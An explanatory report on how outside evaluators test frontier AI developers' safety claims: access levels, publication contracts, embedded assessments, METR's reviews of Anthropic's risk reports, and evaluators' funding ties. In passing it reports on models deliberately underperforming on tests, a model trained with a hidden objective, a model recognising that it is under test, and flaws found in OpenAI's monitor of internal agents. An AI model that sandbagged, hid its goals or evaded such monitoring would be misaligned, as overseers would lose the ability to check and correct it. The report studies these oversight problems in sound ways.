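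Replicators can get stronger evidence by testing models of several sizes. If a method's benefit grows steadily from 1 billion parameters to 70 billion, it is more likely to hold in larger models than if it appears at only one size. Developers could help by publishing results from the same experiment on their own smaller models, so that outsiders can check whether small open models behave similarly.

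### What to ask for when only the company can run the experiment

Some experiments can only be run by the company, whatever access outsiders get, because nobody else has the model or the computing power. An evaluator can still ask the company to run them in a way that leaves it little freedom to choose the result.

The most useful thing an outside evaluator can request is a pair of models, one trained with the safety method and one without it, but otherwise trained the same way. The company gives the models neutral names. The evaluator writes down what difference would count as success, then tests both models with questions the company hasn't seen. If the method works, the evaluator should be able to tell which model had it. Training a second large model from scratch would cost too much, but many safety methods come late in training, so the company could often start both versions from the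 same saved checkpoint.

An evaluator can test a method for detecting hidden problems by asking for a planted fault. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* shows how this might work. Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked teams who did not know the objective to investigate. Anthropic ran the whole exercise itself. In a more independent version, an outsider would choose the fault, and some of the models would have no fault, so that the company could not score well by reporting a fault every time.

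The evaluator should also compare the method with the simplest plausible alternative, since that comparison did the most to change opinions about sparse autoencoders. For a new way of detecting harmful requests, the alternative might be a linear probe; for a new form of training, a sentence of instructions in the prompt. A developer that has spent a year on a sophisticated technique has little reason to spend another month optimizing the simple one, so the evaluator should choose the alternative and, where possible, tune it.

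Evaluators with time to repeat only a few tests can sensibly follow the Frontier Model Forum's advice to start with results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. For each result, they need the exact prompts, scoring rules, full transcripts and a list of every run, including abandoned runs. The company should also state in writing whether the model it tested is the one it sells, and list any differences.

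## What access do outside evaluators get, and who controls what they publish?

An outside evaluator can ask for a pair of models or a list of abandoned runs, but the developer decides whether to provide them and usually has a say in what the evaluator publishes. A contract sets the terms for both access and publication, and those terms can limit what the public learns as much as any weakness in the tests.

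### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how much time they have. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show compliance with the EU's AI Act, calls for "appropriate access" but does not define what that means in practice. The paper proposes three levels of access to fill this gap. The claims in the last two columns are illustrations.

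| Level | Access to the model | Information | A claim it can test | A claim it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: sending prompts and reading answers | Minimal | The model refuses certain dangerous requests | The model lacks the dangerous knowledge |
| AL2 | Grey-box: a partial view behind the answers, such as the model's written reasoning | Substantial | The model does not openly plan to underperform on tests | The model has no such plans that it leaves unwritten |
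| AL3 | White-box: the model's full internal workings | Comprehensive | The model still behaves well when researchers suppress its ability to recognise a test | Staff follow the company's safety procedures |

When a model refuses to answer, testers can't tell whether it doesn't know the answer or has learned not to give it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company therefore let some testers assess hacking and biology skills on models both with and without safeguards. Several organisations could also read the models' raw reasoning because, OpenAI argued, an evaluator might have no other way to notice a model deliberately doing badly on a test. The reasoning is useful only while it stays honest, and Google's training accident showed how easily that can change.

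White-box access also lets an evaluator examine and alter the numbers inside the model. Researchers from Apollo Research, MIT, Harvard and elsewhere have argued that rigorous audits need this access. It matters most when a model recognises that it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

Complete access to a model can't show how a company uses it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example that tests on the model can't show whether the company's monitoring covers every place where it runs the model. To find that out, an evaluator needs access to the company's documents and staff. When METR (2025) reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic, the company supplied existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees. Because all of this evidence came from the company, an evaluator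 would ideally check it against another source, such as system logs.

An evaluator checking a developer's claim that its training did not reward deception needs access to the training itself. Apollo Research proposes "training-run assessments", in which outsiders examine saved versions of the model from different stages, the tasks and reward signals used in training, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo intends to run these assessments itself, so it has an interest in the idea, but it is hard to see how anyone could check the claim without most of these materials.

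Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of AI companies. The levels grade an audit by how much confidence it can justify, rather than by how much access the auditor gets. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, which could support a claim such as "this model's safeguards met the company's standard in March". The next two levels require progressively deeper checks and rely less on the company's word. AAL-4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A claim that a developer has no undisclosed model more dangerous than the ones it reports would need something close to AAL-4, because the auditor would have to rule out a deliberate lie.

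### Time

An evaluator with excellent access but little time may still miss a problem. Suppose a model does something alarming in one of every 10,000 transcripts, and a person can read one transcript every ten minutes. In six weeks of eight-hour days, one reader would read 1,440 transcripts and have about a 13% chance of seeing the behaviour. Six readers working for four months would read about 24,500 and have about a 91% chance. Evaluators can search much faster with software, but they then need time to check what it flags and look for what it misses.

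When outside evaluators start also matters. Apollo notes that by the time outsiders test the final version of a model, the company may have been using it internally for months. A serious finding at that stage could also delay the launch, so the company has more reason to dispute it than it would have had earlier.

### Researchers nobody invited

Many researchers test commercial models under only the terms of service that every customer accepts. These terms commonly forbid users to get around a model's safeguards, which researchers must do to test them. A researcher who tries can lose their account and, in principle, be sued. Midjourney, which sells an image generator, banned the film artist Reid Southen after he showed that the generator would produce near-copies of frames from well-known films.

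Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argue that fear of lawsuits and account suspensions discourages good-faith safety research. Some companies run access programmes for researchers, but a company that chooses the participants can leave out its critics. Longpre and colleagues ask developers to promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend those people's accounts (a technical safe harbour).

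An attacker can claim to be a researcher, and both may trigger a company's automatic systems with the same suspicious prompts. If the company exempted everyone who asked, it would weaken its own safeguards. Universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers, so that the developer doesn't choose its own evaluators. The developer could also suspend suspicious accounts as usual but give researchers a quick appeal. Neither approach would be perfect, but computer security has worked under similar rules for years.

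A safe harbour would give researchers only black-box access to products already on sale. But these researchers have not signed a confidentiality agreement, so they can publish embarrassing results without asking the company first. Evaluators who accept deeper access usually give up some of that freedom.

### Why companies restrict access and publication

Some safety evidence is dangerous to publish. A full transcript of a model explaining how to make a pathogen more infectious would help the people the test was meant to guard against, and a detailed account of how an evaluator got past a filter would show others how to do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites this danger and the need to protect commercially sensitive details of the company's training and computing power as reasons not to publish some evidence.

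Commercial secrecy also has a public benefit. A developer would give fewer evaluators access if it expected them to reveal its training methods to rivals. Anthropic has described some redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". People who worry about the pace of AI development may welcome that, though the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors.

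An outsider's judgement on particular redactions is more useful than a company's general reasons for redacting. METR (2026) considered five redactions in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It concluded that disclosure would have had some downside for Anthropic in every case without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. METR could judge this only because Anthropic had let it see the redacted passages.

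Giving outsiders access also creates a security risk, because each organisation that has it is another target for thieves. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security (METR, 2026). It also sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename (METR, 2026).

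Developers and evaluators both have information to protect. A developer's logs can contain customers' conversations, and employees may speak less frankly if an evaluator might quote them. Evaluators have secrets too, especially their test questions, as the dispute over FrontierMath showed. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptography and specialised hardware as ways to protect both parties. Ideally, an evaluator could run a secret test on a secret model without either side seeing the other's secrets.

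These are good reasons to keep some evidence from the public, but weaker reasons to keep it from a vetted evaluator with secure equipment. They also don't show who should decide what counts as sensitive.

### What the older contracts allowed

In November 2025 OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with outside testers. One extract required evaluators to submit any publication for OpenAI's written approval. It also treated everything an unreleased model produced as confidential, including the evaluator's own results from it. Another extract exempted research based on the publicly available version of a model.

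One extract also made the contract's terms confidential, so an evaluator bound by it could not have told readers, without permission, that OpenAI had approved the text. OpenAI described its review as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several critical-minded organisations published reports under such terms. But readers could not know which reports OpenAI had changed or refused unless the company allowed this to be disclosed.

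Anthropic's older terms gave it similar power. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the company could veto the review or redact any part of it. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers made minor changes after its feedback without altering their conclusions. This is somewhat reassuring, although an unused veto can still influence a draft.

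Several companies took part in a joint exercise in early 2026, and METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report. The companies approved which non-public information the public report could include, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

### The arrangements of autumn 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing made it harder to defend showing outsiders only finished models. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October, and OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November.

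The table compares the three arrangements with the clearest published terms.

| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo Research | OpenAI with Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk assessments, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
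| Staff and duration | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, six weeks |
| What the company may have removed | Sensitive information in set categories | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may tell readers about removals | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How removals affect the conclusions | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

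Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a place to work, and access to its internal tools. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company cannot veto their findings, but the company itself decides whether a passage falls into a category it may redact. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

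The categories may not restrict Anthropic much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) both describe the company's right as covering "any non-public information". This is compatible with the categories if they are very broad, or if these assessments ran under slightly different terms. Either way, almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, since otherwise there would be little point in embedding one. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about AI-driven research, but left the main conclusions in place.

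OpenAI's four agreements differ a good deal in scope. Apollo will examine training, evaluations and internal use, and publish two reports. METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI says METR can set its own priorities within that run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also quotes a preliminary agreement for METR to assess OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers to help them improve safety, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and it is further from an audit than the other three agreements.

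Transluce has set out its terms in the most detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with their raw reasoning. They will also see selected tests, many transcripts and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

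But Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. This is a serious restriction because a developer's most capable model is often unreleased. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with some authority over the company should see the results withheld from the public, but the public will have to trust them to act on those results.

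Payment is less of a problem under these terms than it could have been. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and space. METR relies on donations, but has accepted free access to models and credit for using them. In 2025 OpenAI offered to pay all its outside assessors, whatever their results, and some declined.

### Staff conversations, delays and disputes

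An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from interviewing employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

The rule sensibly guards against reporting an employee's mistakes or office gossip, but it also lets OpenAI keep details out of the report by declining to confirm them, even if the employee's account is the only evidence of a problem. NPR reported that Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it without prior approval. An employee worried about the company would therefore have to raise the concern with the company's knowledge. After the dismissals of Korbak and his colleagues, few employees are likely to volunteer.

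OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for outside assessors, published in September, include time to fix a problem before it is made public. Computer security researchers have long worked this way, because announcing a flaw before the company has fixed it helps attackers. That reasoning doesn't cover every finding. If an evaluator concludes that a company's safety argument is weak, publishing that conclusion does little to help attackers, and a delay mostly helps the company prepare its answer. The delay can also mean that the report appears after a newer model has replaced the one it describes.

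Transluce takes disagreements with OpenAI about access or redactions first to its contact at the company, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, though it can also approach the committee directly. This is better than letting the team under assessment make the final decision, but the committee still belongs to the foundation that governs OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which generally restrict how soon people can move between an evaluator and the company it examines.

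The most useful change since 2025 may be the evaluators' right to describe the limits they worked under, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Under the older OpenAI terms, a reader might have mistaken a heavily edited report for a complete one. A reader who knows that a conclusion rests on redacted evidence can treat it as the evaluator's word and weigh it by the evaluator's track record.

### Is this employee-level access?

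Several AI safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's pilot falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages, which might show what staff say to one another when they aren't preparing answers for evaluators. Von Arx also pointed out that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. An evaluator restricted to approved people and documents can answer the questions in the contract but may never learn that an important question was left out.

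Altman's promise, as he worded it, remains unfulfilled, and the participants have not claimed otherwise. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access". Neither organization has any reason to understate its access.

OpenAI responds that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That may well be true, but it does not address the complaint about scope.

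A narrow assessment can still be useful. An evaluator with the full records of one large training run may learn more about that run than one with a week of broad access to the company. Mowshowitz takes roughly this view. He is glad OpenAI ran the pilot, since nobody forced it to, but he insists that the pilot doesn't meet the pledge. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, but they have not finalised the details.

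Such arrangements are voluntary, which is also their main weakness. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), written a month before Anthropic published its terms, argues that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can take back any authority METR has, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. A developer that ended its evaluators' access would get bad publicity, especially after such public promises, but letting a short pilot lapse would draw far less attention than expelling a permanently embedded team. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

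## What have outside reviews of companies' risk claims found, and did companies act on them?

Even under restrictive contracts, outside evaluators have found faults in developers' arguments about risk. METR, for example, reviewed Anthropic several times in 2026 and twice examined whether AI was starting to automate research. In March, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 presented the evidence clearly on the whole, but METR's next review was harsher.

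### A survey of 16 people

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. A model that could do researchers' jobs might speed up dangerous work, including the development of more powerful AI. Anthropic's models already scored near the top of most of its tests for this ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

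The crucial survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), METR pointed out that the lowest probability respondents could choose was "<50% chance". If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, so the survey could not show that the risk was very low.

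Five of the 16 first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic messaged those five to clarify what they meant but did not question the other 11 in the same way. METR had no reason to think that the company had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But following up on just the worrying answers can only make the result more reassuring, because nobody checks whether the other respondents should have been more worried.

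Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and in effect counted the missing answer as a no. METR proposed the more accurate summary that, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer.

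METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. The company had argued only that the model could not fully automate research, but progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments while people chose the direction.

Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. METR accepted it because its own tests had shown the model's limits, and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible account of it automating a dangerous field. Some of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model.

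METR wrote a second version of the review on the assumption that Anthropic would admit to the missing answer and correct a smaller error in how it described the question. METR also asked for a "<1% chance" option, more respondents, neutral wording and measures that would give earlier warning, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the policy changes since February, which fits METR's criticism but does not show that METR prompted the change.

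### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic raised two of the four risk ratings in its August report, though neither went above "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised one of them, the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, from "very low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

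On automated research, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version of the report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

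The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader could easily have concluded that the company was well below the threshold, when the company thought it might be above it.

In a review published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which is meant to be reached before the danger arrives. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026).

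### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

On the same day, METR published a larger assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of that speed came from AI. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. It also studied benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models itself.

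The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The true uncertainty is wider than the interval. As Brinsa explains, the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. When METR varied its assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks, it got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

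Inside access clearly improved this part of the work. The scores of the unreleased models make it hard to explain the trend as a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared. Someone who looked only at released models could explain it that way, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI).

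Four months earlier, Thomas Kwa of METR had tried to estimate a related quantity from public information alone. Anthropic had announced that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents must have more than doubled a researcher's total output if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some colleagues at METR disagreed, and outsiders could not check his assumption about the code. Even if Kwa was right, doubling a researcher's output does not necessarily make the company's models improve twice as fast.

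In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure for their own work, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, in keeping with its earlier doubts about the survey of 16. Research as a whole may also speed up less than individual work does, because a researcher who can now set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

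Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with a clear goal and a gradable result. They would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and they confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

### Relying on a conclusion without its evidence

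Developers had redacted METR's earlier work much more lightly. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, the redactions covered details of a checklist, some long extracts of the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. Replying to a reader on METR's behalf, Sato said none of them affected the conclusions. Anthropic removed nothing from METR's May review or from the lighter review by Jurkovic and colleagues in October. But in November it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

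The missing evidence affects some of METR's findings far more than others.

| METR's finding | What readers can examine | What readers must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores are rising about 1.9 times as fast | The interval, the alternative estimates and their assumptions | That the internal scores are accurate |
| Models are improving about twice as fast overall | The benchmark trend | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
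| AI caused most of the acceleration | Staff interviews and polls, as METR describes them | Some of the evidence that METR used to weigh other causes |
| No bottleneck is holding progress back | The conclusion itself | The details of possible bottlenecks and Anthropic's forecasts |

Readers can be fairly confident that Anthropic's progress has sped up, since almost all the published evidence supports this. The figure of two is less certain, and the 80% is an informed guess. The finding about bottlenecks matters most because it bears on whether the acceleration will continue, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to check.

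METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Another expert might have interpreted it differently, and METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Withholding evidence does the most harm in such cases, because readers depend on the evaluator's judgement as well as its honesty. When the question is simple, such as how many people answered a survey, a trustworthy evaluator's report can replace the data.

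METR's record is some reason to trust that judgement. In May it criticised Anthropic's survey when the company could still have vetoed the review, and in November it contradicted Anthropic's public account of its own progress.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic's agreement is weaker evidence for the findings than it might seem. Admitting that AI development is speeding up could hurt a company whose chief executive has called for a slowdown, but Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast.

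On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, saying the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

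Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a reason not to publish something doesn't justify keeping it from a parliamentary committee. Byrne has a point, since a rival would learn nothing from a report that stayed confidential. Anthropic could fairly reply that every extra reader makes a leak more likely, but that risk is a better reason for strict handling, perhaps in a secure reading room, than for refusal.

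### What the reviewers did not examine

An outside review can also give false comfort about matters it didn't cover. METR's May review covered only automated research, and METR said it had not looked at the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic later found a serious error in that part of the report. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's filters for bioweapons content had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic took 11 months to notice the gap, and in August it downgraded its February verdict.

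METR might not have caught this even if it had reviewed those sections, because documents and interviews rarely reveal a fault that staff don't know about. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the error, but until it did, anyone who used the February verdict was relying on a mistaken belief.

Companies can also narrow a review while it is under way. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. The check would have tested whether Anthropic devotes as much computing power to safety as its public statements might lead people to expect, so the public still has only Anthropic's word on that.

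### Can private checking replace public evidence?

In a September essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argued that people were too eager to have outsiders "verify" safety claims. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Cotra's first reason is that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to prove or disprove. The second is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a company that reports good scores on alignment benchmarks may simply have trained its models to do well on them.

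An outsider who certifies that an AI system is under control is therefore giving an opinion on an unsettled scientific question, and Cotra thinks such opinions should be open to challenge like any others in science. She wants evaluators to form hypotheses about risk, find ways to test them and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but they wouldn't have to trust that every difficult judgement was correct.

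Cotra expects three benefits from publication. Companies could learn enough about each other's safety practices to try them, whereas competition and the law mean they can rarely share such details privately. Scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company staff from moving fast, could help set standards. Other experts could tell careful evaluators from lenient ones, which would make it harder for a company to choose a lenient one.

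Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure that the access companies have promised produces useful results. METR had what it called unprecedented access for its November assessment, yet readers received little of the evidence behind its most important conclusions. Seeing more documents may make an evaluator's opinion better informed, but it doesn't let anyone else test that opinion.

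Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes the approach that Cotra doubts, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. METR's reviews suggest that this works well for narrow factual claims. METR could show that Anthropic's summary of its survey was wrong because the summary made a definite statement about 16 people. It could not verify the claim that the risk was "very low" in the same way, and had to bring in other evidence and form its own view. Apollo's approach would be more useful if developers broke their broad verdicts into smaller, falsifiable claims.

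The main difficulty for Cotra's position is that companies control the evidence, and Anthropic would probably have shown METR much less if everything had to be published. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time make complete openness impossible. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, which she considers fairly close to her ideal, included an appendix on methods but left out the prompts and code.

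Private checking is therefore better than no outside check, but it cannot settle a disagreement among experts because only one side has seen the data.

### Did companies act on the findings?

A developer can welcome an outside review without changing anything. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, is the broadest attempt so far to find out how often companies respond. Researchers collected evaluations of leading AI models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, then narrowed the set.

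| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports, March 2023 to August 2026 | 449 |
| Distinct findings in those reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Findings that met preset criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings without a specific, proportionate, publicly documented response | 154 |

A finding counted as adverse only if it was empirical and pointed to a possible hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. This was sensible because companies can't easily object to being judged by their own standards. A response counted only if the company publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. By this measure, 25 of the significant findings got an adequate response and the other 86% did not.

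Requiring attribution makes the results easier to check, but it also means the study cannot show how often companies did nothing. A company may fix a flaw quietly to avoid alerting attackers, or describe the fix in a system card without mentioning the outsiders who found the problem. It may already have known about the flaw, or have withdrawn the model. Companies had also had little time to respond to findings from summer 2026.

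The researchers found documented company responses to 14% of the significant findings. That figure would be the same whether companies acted on only 14% and always publicly credited the evaluators, or acted on half and gave credit in 28% of those cases (0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14). The study is therefore strong evidence that the public usually can't tell whether a company has dealt with a problem, but much weaker evidence that companies ignore most problems.

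The definition may also miss some of the good that reviews do. If METR prompts Anthropic to correct the summary of its survey, the public record becomes more accurate, but the correction probably would not count because it is not a safeguard.

A documented response does not prove that a company has solved the problem. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched those affecting systems in use, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this. An announced fix is itself a safety claim by an interested party, so someone outside the company needs to repeat the original test to confirm it.

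The Belfer Center researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. They recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and verifying the fixes. Even just requiring a company to answer every significant finding by a deadline, in confidence where necessary, would at least let a regulator tell whether the company had fixed a problem quietly or neglected it.

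## Are the outside evaluators independent, and does disclosing their ties help?

The organisations that found these faults also have ties to the developers. Some accept fees or free computing power from them, some rely on donors whose wealth comes from AI, and many hire people who used to work for a developer. Like a company researcher's salary, these ties are conflicts of interest but don't prove bias.

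### Fees, gifts and free computing

Three of the evaluators now working inside OpenAI have made different choices about funding. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. Apollo Research prefers to charge for its work, and its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in more established industries. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* permits both fees and gifts if Transluce discloses them.

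| | METR | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from developers | None accepted | Usually a market rate, never dependent on the result | Allowed if disclosed; no paid evaluations by November 2026 |
| Other support | Donations, but none from staff of leading developers; "significant free tokens" (credit for using models) | No grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate | Donations, including from developers' staff; may accept computing credits |
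| Staff with a financial interest in the developer | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest | Recuses them | Recuses them, and counts the interests of spouses and dependants |

A fee that doesn't depend on the result still leaves the evaluator hoping for another contract. Refusing fees removes that hope but makes the evaluator depend on donors, who may have interests too. In 2025 Transluce received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. Transluce is now assessing OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals. If the larger share from Anthropic employees affects its judgement at all, it could make Transluce too harsh on OpenAI rather than too kind.

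Goodfire, another of OpenAI's embedded assessors, has a similar tie, because Anthropic invested in it in April 2025. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman points this out in a critical essay on evaluators' independence, but notes that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

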